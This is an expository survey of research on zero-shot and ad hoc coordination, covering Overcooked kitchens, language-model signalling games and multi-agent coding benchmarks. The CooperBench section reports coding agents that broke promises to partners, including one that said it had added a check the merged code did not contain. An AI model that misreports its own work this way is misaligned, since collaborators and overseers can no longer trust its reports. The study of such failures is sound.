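The central task in ad hoc teamwork is learning a partner's habits during play. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed ad hoc teamwork as a challenge for AI in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Human teams usually practise together, and robot teams share a protocol or what Stone calls a "locker room agreement", a plan settled before the match. An ad hoc team player joins teammates that other people programmed, so it cannot fix a strategy in advance and must be ready to work out which of many kinds of teammate it has met. Researchers who choose a population of partners to train such a player are in effect guessing which teammates it will meet.

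### Unfamiliar situations or clashing habits

Two agents may fail to coordinate because their conventions are incompatible, or because one leads the other into a situation it never encountered in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the second problem explains most failures in the original kitchens.

A small game isolates this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always name the animal without any prior agreement. Pairs trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed random buttons scored perfectly with everyone.

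To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues paired ten separately trained agents with one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued in self-play, but started its games from these situations. The table gives average scores with an agent's own partner and then with partners from other runs.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved situations |
|---|---|---|
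| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Scores with new partners more than doubled in the last two kitchens, although no agent had trained with an agent from another run. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. When both cooks see everything, each can work out a good joint plan anew from the current state of the game, and they clash only if their plans conflict at that moment.

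The gap is still 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where cooks can circulate in either direction, so clashing conventions may account for part of it. The procedure is more useful for diagnosis than for training agents to play with strangers, because all ten runs share one store of situations.

### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn to cook in arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself and never in the five original kitchens.

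Agents trained in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues think such agents learn sequences of moves ("go to the third square and interact") rather than the task.

Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored higher with the many-kitchen agent than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), but lower than with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. E3T had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. People still rated the many-kitchen agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with it least. An agent may score lower because it gives way to a person's inefficient plan, so scores and ratings measure partly different things.

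Training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested many-environment self-play on a game in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal positions, self-play scored about half as much as their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play.

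Zhang and colleagues apply Fictitious Co-Play to generated kitchens. The agent trains with six partners, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of its own training. Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues add a second task, in which the agent predicts the next state of the kitchen from its own action and what it has seen. It can do this well only if it anticipates what its partner will do. Without this task, the agent's scores with new partners fell clearly.

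In their study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of the same two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The study did not test E3T, so it is unclear whether E3T or the new agent would score higher with people.

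The agent's partners were no more varied than those of other methods. On a measure of how differently a population's members act in the same situation, they scored 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the population from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. So the new agent's advantage probably comes from the kitchens and the prediction task.

Zhang and colleagues could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. The people this estimate placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with Overcooked, though estimated skill and reported experience matched only loosely. The agent also adapted its play to the partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion while one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it used the nearer pot and left the partner to bring another onion. With a beginner,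 it filled the pot that needed only one, which guaranteed a soup.

Almost all of this work pairs one person with one agent. An exception is *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), whose 30 participants played either one-on-one with an agent or in teams of two people and an agent.

### Kitchens with a secret recipe

Gessler and colleagues' new benchmark, OvercookedV2, makes agents depend on what their partner knows. Cooks see only nearby squares, the required recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see it. A wrong dish can cost points. There are three types of kitchen, each in two sizes:

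- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but both cooks see whether a delivery was right. They have to invent a signal and check whether it works.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback, and a cook shows the recipe by starting to make it.

Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that agents from other runs did not understand. In these kitchens, Gessler and colleagues' remedy for the old kitchens, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play all failed to eliminate the difference between agents' scores with their own partners and with partners from other runs. In the smaller Test-Time kitchen, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with partners from other runs.

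Chirra and colleagues tested the coding agents that had done well in Yokai on the same kitchens, giving them two hours to write each program. The table shows their average scores with partners from other runs.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
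| Test-Time, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |

Some of the programs signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and settle on a new one. This is what Stone and colleagues asked of an ad hoc team player, though the programs do it only with partners that language models also wrote.

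The models may have read about these kitchens. Both Claude models could name all six, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could redraw any of them exactly. The programs worked well together in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the scores. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people in Overcooked.

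## Language models that must match without talking

A network trained by reinforcement learning starts with no meaning attached to words like "left" or "red", and Other-Play ignores such labels by design. A language model can play a game from written rules without training on that game, so the words can serve as cues. Two models may match because the same label stands out to both, as Grand Central Station did to Schelling's respondents, or fail because they interpret the label differently.

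In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Adrian Hayler, Shashank Chirra and colleagues tested how well this works on nine small games. They used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the situation at each turn and answers with a move. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role. The researchers prompted both kinds to do as well as possible with independently built partners.

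### The Cat and Dog game

One of the nine games comes from the work on off-belief learning. Ann sees a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, each with probability ½. Ben cannot see the animal, but he can see a light bulb that Ann controls. In her only move, Ann removes the wall, turns the light on, leaves it off, or ends the game. If the game goes on, Ben names an animal or opts out.

| Ann | Ben | Shared payoff |
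|---|---|---|
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he now sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Reads the signal as she meant it | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Reads it the opposite way | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Opts out | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | – | 1 |

If the pair had agreed that "on" means cat, they would get 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well, so strangers cannot tell which one to use. Let q be the probability that Ben reads the signal as Ann meant it. If he always names an animal, signalling is worth

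10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is 0 at even odds and beats the safe 5 only if q is above 3/4. Ben needs much less confidence. Once he has seen the light, naming an animal beats opting out if he is more than 52.5 per cent sure. A Ben with a slight hunch will therefore guess, and Ann should remove the wall unless she has good reason to think he shares her code.

### Two models, two natural signals

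Five models wrote programs for this game. The table gives a program's average score with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by the other models.

| Model | Same program | Same model, another program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
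| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

Nearly every program signalled with the light. The middle column rests on only three pairings per model, so Grok's 3.3 means that two pairs matched and one did not. The last column is clearer evidence. Every model averaged far less with the others than the 5 it could have got by removing the wall.

Many programs relied on some kind of order, but they used different ones. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "on" with "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "off" with "cat".

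Text agents had the same trouble. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Ann and GPT-5.2 played Ben. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose "light on = cat". GPT-5.2 wrote that "light on = dog" was the natural convention because a light suggests an active warning, and its reasoning did not mention opting out.

Hayler and colleagues also prompted each text agent 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B, playing Ann, turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Ben no information about the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, used the strategy that works best with a stranger. As Ann they removed the wall, and as Ben they opted out if they saw only the light.

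### The same game in other words

Changing the wording of Cat and Dog does not change the payoffs, so a player who reasons only from the payoffs should play the same way. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B, playing as Ann, end the game more often. A translation can also reverse a convention based on alphabetical order, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

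In another variant, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy. This should have helped a model with a consistent idea of the natural code, since the pair could then collect 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Since the light is then on either way, the partner can only guess, which scores 0 on average. Qwen3-14B and OLMo also removed the wall less often, in about half the cases with a dog, down from over 95 per cent.

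More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often ended in the assumption of a shared code that did not exist. Newer models went the other way, to very different degrees. The table shows how often each removed the wall as Ann:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
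|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. These figures cover only Ann's half of the game. A model that always signals could still score 10 with its own copies if they all used the same code, but it would be taking a risk with any other partner.

### Labels that help and labels that mislead

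Agents with shared associations can also score higher than any method that ignores labels. In Tiny Hanabi, Ann and Ben each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. Ann chooses A, B or C, and Ben sees her choice before making his own. If both choose B, they get 8 whatever cards they hold. To get 10 every time, Ann has to use A and C to tell Ben which card she has.

In one version, either of two codes works: A for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 when paired, because nearly all of them matched the order of the letters to the order of the numbers. An algorithm that treats the two codes as interchangeable could do no better than 8.

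The original version should be easier, since its payoffs allow only one code to earn 10 every time: A for 2 and C for 1. But programs from different models averaged only 6.5. Some followed the payoffs, while others followed alphabetical order, which had settled the tie in the other version but led to a worse code here.

A lever game shows the same conflict. One lever has a payoff of 1.01, slightly higher than the rest, and another is labeled "big red arrow". Either lever would work if everyone chose it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

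Text agents were better than code agents at using meanings as people do. In the Hint-Guess game, Ann has to show Ben one of her own cards to tell him which of his cards is the target. Suppose Ben holds 1A and 2B, Ann holds 1A and 3C, and the target is 2B. Showing 1A would point to Ben's 1A, so she shows 3C and he infers that she means his other card. Text agents gave the hint a person would give in every test of this kind of inference, and in 94 per cent of the tests that also required judging which cards were similar. Code agents sorted the cards and matched them by position, which worked only if the partner had chosen the same sorting rule.

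Reading the rules can also help a language model avoid bad equilibria that reinforcement learners get stuck in. In one game, Ann sees whether Ben's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline. If she jumps and he pulls the lever, the pair gains only when it releases the trampoline. Never jumping and never pulling is an equilibrium, and QMIX and MAPPO usually converge to it. Several language models wrote programs in which Ann jumps only for the trampoline and Ben treats her jump as the signal to pull.

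### What stands out to models and to people

To compare models directly with people, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models the questions from an earlier focal-point study of around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The study had 14 questions for each city, each with a short list of options. Participants either chose freely, guessed what a partner had chosen, or tried to match a partner.

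The measure is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5. The Llama and Qwen models in the table date from 2024. In the rows marked "as a local", the prompt stated that the model and its human partner were both from the city.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, choosing freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
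| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match as a local | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, choosing freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, trying to match as a local | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models often matched as well as people or better. But people's scores rose sharply when they tried to match, while the models' scores hardly moved, which suggests that much of the models' success came from giving similar answers anyway. The table also compares models only within one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven open models from three families, people clearly outscored them on the Nottingham questions.

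The answers themselves often differed:

| Options | People's usual answer | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Often the first on the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
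| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Mostly chocolate |

Two copies can match by choosing the first option if they see the same list, but the researchers shuffled the order. With more reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote longer justifications but often still chose the first option.

Different hints helped on different questions. Prompting the models to think as a local moved nearly all of them to Saturday night, for a score of 4.74, but did not help on the Florida question. There, a prompt recommending the option least like the others led them to Ontario, the only option outside the United States. This raised their score to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, though the models and people had settled on different places.

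A high score among models is a poor guide to how well they would match people. Replacing part of a human sample with GPT-oss-120B lowered the matching index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the prompt about the city, the drops were 0.09 and 0.49. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the ordinary prompt told them that their partner was another language model, so they had no reason to choose what people would.

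### Copies that have to do different things

Thinking alike helps two agents when they should do the same thing, but it can hinder them when they should act differently. Hayler and colleagues modelled one of their games on a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to give way. In the game, two agents are at opposite ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2's program let that agent go first. Either rule gets the pair through in six turns if both agents follow it. The agents can use their positions to break the tie, but they still need to agree on which position goes first.

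In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 tests in which copies of the same model played one-round games and could not communicate. They tested 13 models and told each copy only that the other players ran the same model. They also rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination.

They scored the pair's joint payoff so that 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 the best outcome and −1 the worst. In the phone game, Ann and Ben would score 0 if they tossed coins, 1 if exactly one of them always redialled and −1 if they always did the same thing. Only two of the seven two-player games reward both players for the same outcomes:

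| Game | What the players want | Shared interest? | Score of GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | To choose the same action | Yes | 0.86–1.00 |
| Anti-coordination | To choose different actions | Yes | 0.86–1.00 |
| Stag Hunt | To cooperate, if the other does | No, a lone cooperator loses | 0.86–1.00 |
| Chicken | To hold firm while the other yields | No | 0.86–1.00 |
| Battle of the sexes | To match, but on different actions | No | 0.47–0.60 |
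| Prisoner's dilemma | To defect, though both do better by cooperating | No | 0.47–0.60 |
| Public goods | To benefit without contributing | No | 0.47–0.60 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did even better, reaching the best joint outcome in five of the seven games. The 11 open models were much less consistent. Gemma 3 12B came close to the two frontier models when copies had to match. When copies had to differ, it scored below −0.5, as did Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B. In a game with two options, a score of −0.5 means the copies differ a quarter of the time, so they would do better by tossing coins. Larger open models did no better than smaller ones.

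Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a player number or other signal to break the tie, but that does not explain why the frontier models succeeded. As in the phone game, copies with exactly the same information can do no better than choose at random, which scores 0 if every mismatch has the same payoff. A pair that averages 0.86 or more must therefore have had some way to tell its members apart. The most likely one is the experiment's own labels, since it queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. Strong models may have done better than weak ones because they used these labels, much as StarCraft agents that share a network can use their ID numbers.

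Results were much weaker in games between two teams of two or three agents each. None of these is a pure common-payoff game, but two come close. In one, both teams gain when they split their actions in similar proportions, and in the other they gain only if each team reaches a target. With two options, the best models scored 0.13 in the first game, and all the open models scored between 0.06 and 0.59 in the second. With a third option, the models that had scored 0.13 scored below 0, and scores in the target game fell to between −0.02 and 0.24. A team of three can divide itself between two options in four ways and among three options in ten, so each agent has more possibilities to consider. The two frontier models were left out because of the cost, so the results do not show how well they would handle teams.

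### Agreeing on principles instead of conventions

Designers who cannot agree on a code for every game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added it to each agent's prompt. Under these principles, an agent should avoid a plan if its signals could be swapped for an equivalent set, or if two interchangeable players could exchange the roles it assigns. In Cat and Dog, the principles rule out both possible meanings of the light, so the wall is the remaining option.

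Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 then played each other in every combination as text agents. Their average score was 3.3 without the principles, and every pairing averaged exactly 5 with the principles. Showing the models good play from three other games instead raised the average only to 4.3. Each pairing played just five games, but the scores with the principles did not vary. Programs by different models also improved in Cat and Dog, from an average of −0.5 to 4.5.

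The principles reduced the rate of coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, when each model played as a text agent with copies of itself. They helped code agents little except in Cat and Dog and the lever game with the arrow. The agents' programs often followed the advice in the main case but did not handle unusual situations.

The advice also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, the players learn the right answer after each round, and playing safe every time yields 50. Without the advice, text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 when playing with copies of themselves and those based on GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, but both got exactly 50 with it. The study counted this as an improvement in the failure rate because it classed only totals below 50 as failures.

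In the longer game, the pair need not agree on a code beforehand. Ann can signal in the first round while Ben opts out for 0.5. He then sees which answer was right, infers the code and follows it for nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that did this in a harder version, where neither player knew at first which signal each of Ann's buttons produced. Grok 4.1 Fast's program for that version set aside two rounds for learning, during which Ann's choice of button did not depend on the answer. A Ben who starts inferring the code after one round would get it wrong.

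In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses, with a penalty of 1,000, if both stay on it too long. Caution improved Grok 4.1 Fast's average score from −150 to −16, even though its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The agents stopped breaking the bridge but more often stood waiting for each other, which the study also counted as failure.

Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than rely on arbitrary conventions. That is reasonable when a mismatch is very harmful and the agents meet only once, but less so when they can learn from one another. The team also had models evolve the principles by proposing changes and keeping those that helped separately written programs work together in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. This produced a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that make sense under several readings of the situation. It helped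 Grok 4.1 Fast more than the hand-written principles did and modestly improved coordination between different models. Neither set of instructions improved text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

### Newer models and repeated testing

The programs in these nine games were single attempts, mostly by models from late 2025. The coding agents in Yokai and Overcooked could revise theirs, and Chirra and colleagues found that revision was essential for scoring consistently high with programs from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its own program against. Each run also received a differently worded prompt, so the matches did not depend on identical wording.

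The choice of model mattered too. The table shows average scores in a larger version of Yokai, with 16 cards:

| Model | Same program | Another run's program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The two newest models scored almost as well when paired with a program from another run. They also tended to do best when paired with each other. Chirra and colleagues tested three larger games instead of the nine small ones, so it is still unclear whether these models would remove the wall in Cat and Dog.

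In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), one model instance writes a text meant to lead another to the right word of a pair, and the two share no memory. Seven models did this well when they could write freely. Most did much worse when the text was constrained, though Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its success. Instances of different models did consistently worse together than instances of the same model.

The instructions can matter as much as a model's ability. Chirra and colleagues asked some coding agents to maximise their score with their own copy and others to maximise it with independently written partners. Under the first instruction, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but lost more when they were paired with another run's program. Under the second, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with other runs' programs.

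## Language-model agents sharing a software task

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs, and they can usually send one another messages. In theory, agents that share everything they have seen can act as one, as in the tiger problem, but two coding agents that split a job often do worse than one agent doing all of it.

### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents coordinate on 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent has one feature to add and its own copy of the code. It cannot see its partner's feature or edits but can send messages at any time. Git, a version-control program, then merges the two sets of edits. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The table gives success rates in per cent.

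| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps but barely changed success rates. They did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same block of code and Git cannot combine the edits.

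*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken. If no agent could have passed those pairs, GPT-5's pass rates on the rest would be 67 per cent for one agent and 39 per cent for two agents working together. The rates in the table may therefore be too low, but the ratio between them would not change.

### How a pair fails while talking

One of Khatua and colleagues' cases shows how messages can prevent a merge conflict without preventing failure. The Jinja library has a function that groups items, for example users by city. One agent had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, that decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It had to be off by default, to match the library's sorting function. The other agent had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. The pair failed as follows:

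1. Both options belong in the same list of settings at the top of the function, so separate edits there would conflict.
2. The agents noticed this and exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about line numbers and who would edit what.
3. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both options in its own edit. It therefore needed a default for an option that nobody had asked it to build.
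4. It reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither agent noticed the contradiction or checked the other's code.

The agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. One sentence stating the default and asking the partner to copy it exactly would have prevented the failure.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42 per cent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not see its copy of the code, so it could not verify the report. The remaining 26 per cent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

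Agents can also misunderstand a message that both have read. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a model the same maze, with different squares hidden from each, and required them to agree on every move. In one run, one agent wrote positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). The mix-up was not obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same under either reading. As in the left-or-right problem, either convention would have worked if both agents had used it.

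Most of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone, even when the single agent also had to combine two partial maps. Having a stronger model write the first few messages closed much of the gap for weaker models. For instance, the stronger o3 opened by defining a coordinate system and stating the starting position, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map's symbols meant.

### Lack of skill or lack of coordination

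A pair of agents may fail because they coordinate badly or because one of them cannot write its part. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations using 155 pairs of requests that different developers might make of one codebase. In 85 pairs, the requests collide, as when one asks for sorting that ignores capital letters and the other for descending order, so both agents rewrite the same sorting command. In the other 70, the two pieces of code must share an interface, such as the format in which one passes data to the other.

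The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 colliding pairs and 35 interface pairs. Token use is relative to that of one agent doing both jobs, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

| Arrangement | Success (%), colliding / interface | Cost, colliding / interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 / 86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lead agent with two subagents | 58 / 77 | 1.58 / 1.18 |
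| Two agents, one after the other | 54 / 77 | 1.18 / 1.12 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16 / 57 | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| At the same time, aware of each other | 26 / 60 | 1.14 / 1.21 |
| The same, with messages | 20 / 63 | 1.42 / 1.43 |
| The same, with messages and the partner's request | 56 / 83 | 2.74 / 1.31 |

Lack of skill explains most of the single agent's failures. In 92 per cent of them, its code did something other than what the tests required. When it could run the tests while working, it solved 98 per cent of the colliding pairs. Two agents working in parallel, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38 per cent. When agents working in parallel failed on colliding pairs, in 58 per cent of cases each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two passed both sets. Six combinations of open models and agent software showed the same pattern.

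The last row of the table is closest to what theory recommends, because each agent starts with its partner's information. The agents could have shared this information themselves by pasting their requests into a message, but about a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21 to 23 per cent of messages before making their first edit. Agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work.

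Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed. Small differences in variable names or quotation marks caused conflicts. In other runs, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code. When the agents knew each other's requests, they succeeded in 61 per cent of runs in which they named an owner for the disputed code and 29 per cent of runs in which they did not.

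Code that merges without conflicts may still not work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reports tests in which one agent relied on code that another was changing, using 12 small functions from Django, a web framework. The edits interfered in 97 per cent of cases, and an ideal message about the change fixed 82 per cent of these failures.

All these benchmarks select tasks that need coordination, so they do not show how often trouble occurs in ordinary work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) gives some idea by merging 747 pairs of changes that AI agents had proposed to the same projects at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different ones. However, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared the two kinds of pair within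 the same 60 projects and found a smaller gap, 28.3 against 43.3 per cent (p = 0.078). Mixing products may therefore not cause the extra conflicts.

### Leads, roles and shared records

A lead agent sees the whole job and assigns the parts. In Mediratta and colleagues' test, using a lead recovered most of the loss for Claude Opus 4.8. It recovered less for the open models, which solved 46 per cent of colliding pairs with a lead and 60 per cent when working alone. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a related system called CAID, in which a central manager works out which tasks depend on others and gives each agent a separate workspace.

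Assigning work beforehand is more effective than warning agents about collisions. In nine scripted scenarios from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents with no coordination succeeded in one, agents that received warnings succeeded in four, and agents with a planner succeeded in all nine. The warnings came too late when agents edited at the same moment. When 32 agents rewrote one file, there were no conflicts with the planner and 31 with the other two arrangements.

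Having agents work in turn also recovers much of the loss. As in the lexicographic convention, the agents have a fixed order, so the later agent can adapt to the earlier one's choice. But the second agent sometimes overwrites the first agent's work, and did so about twice as often when it could see who had made which edits. It tended to treat its partner's edits as failed attempts at its own task. Working in turn also loses the time that parallel work could save, which Mediratta and colleagues did not measure. They argue that neither taking turns nor a central lead is practical when thousands of developers send agents to one codebase.

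Fixed roles, such as analyst, designer and programmer, have a weaker record. In one programming task in *AgentRoom* (2026), a pipeline that passed work from role to role averaged 0.33 over six runs, while two agents editing a live shared workspace scored 0.67 over 14 runs with the same computing budget. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, found that a single agent reviewed code about as well as teams of specialists, and sometimes better.

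Agents can use a shared record to see what others have claimed or finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, stored such a record inside Git, and the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78 per cent to zero. But a record helps only if agents act on it. Du and colleagues gave new team members rules that earlier teams had developed, such as having changes to an interface reviewed before merging them. Teams without the rules passed 25.4 per cent of behavioural tests, teams given the rules as text passed 34.6 per cent, and teams whose software also enforced the rules passed 41.2 per cent.

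Chance can easily look like a gain from coordination. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two teams on 100 tasks, one with a shared store of information and one without. On the first attempt the store was empty, so the teams were effectively identical, yet their results differed on 33 tasks. On the second attempt, when the store contained information, it gave no detectable benefit.

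### Choosing one way of working

Agents can also disagree about how to collaborate. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that this is a problem of equilibrium selection. One agent may expect the team to divide the job, while another expects everyone to propose a full solution and then debate. Either plan works if all agents follow it, but mixing the two does not. Existing systems specify what the agents can see but not which plan to follow, so a small change in a prompt can move the team from one plan to another.

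Their solution uses an entropy bonus, like the one that helped separately trained Hanabi agents agree, but its size, α, can differ between agents and situations. Each agent then chooses as in Boltzmann exploration with temperature α, and a high enough α again leaves only one equilibrium.

In their smallest example, two agents get 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R and 0 otherwise. An agent that expects its partner to choose L with probability x values L at x and R at 0.7(1 − x), so it chooses L with probability

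1 / (1 + e^(−(1.7x − 0.7)/α))

In a symmetric equilibrium, this probability equals x. At α = 0.1, the agents can settle into choosing L nearly always or R nearly always. When α exceeds about 0.26, the equilibrium that favours R disappears, because random choices of L become frequent enough to draw both agents away from R. At α = 0.3, each agent chooses L 96 per cent of the time, and their average payoff is 0.92.

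As in the lever game, however, the bonus cannot break a tie, so two agents choosing between equally good ways to divide a file would still need a signal or a convention.

The full system also has a coordinator, which sends three other agents a strategy message of at most 70 tokens and combines their answers. One version leaves the language models unchanged and trains small networks to choose each model's settings, such as how random its output is. It beat the best comparable prompting method by an average of 4.3 percentage points on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. The other version also trains the language models together and beat comparable teams by 8.5 points.

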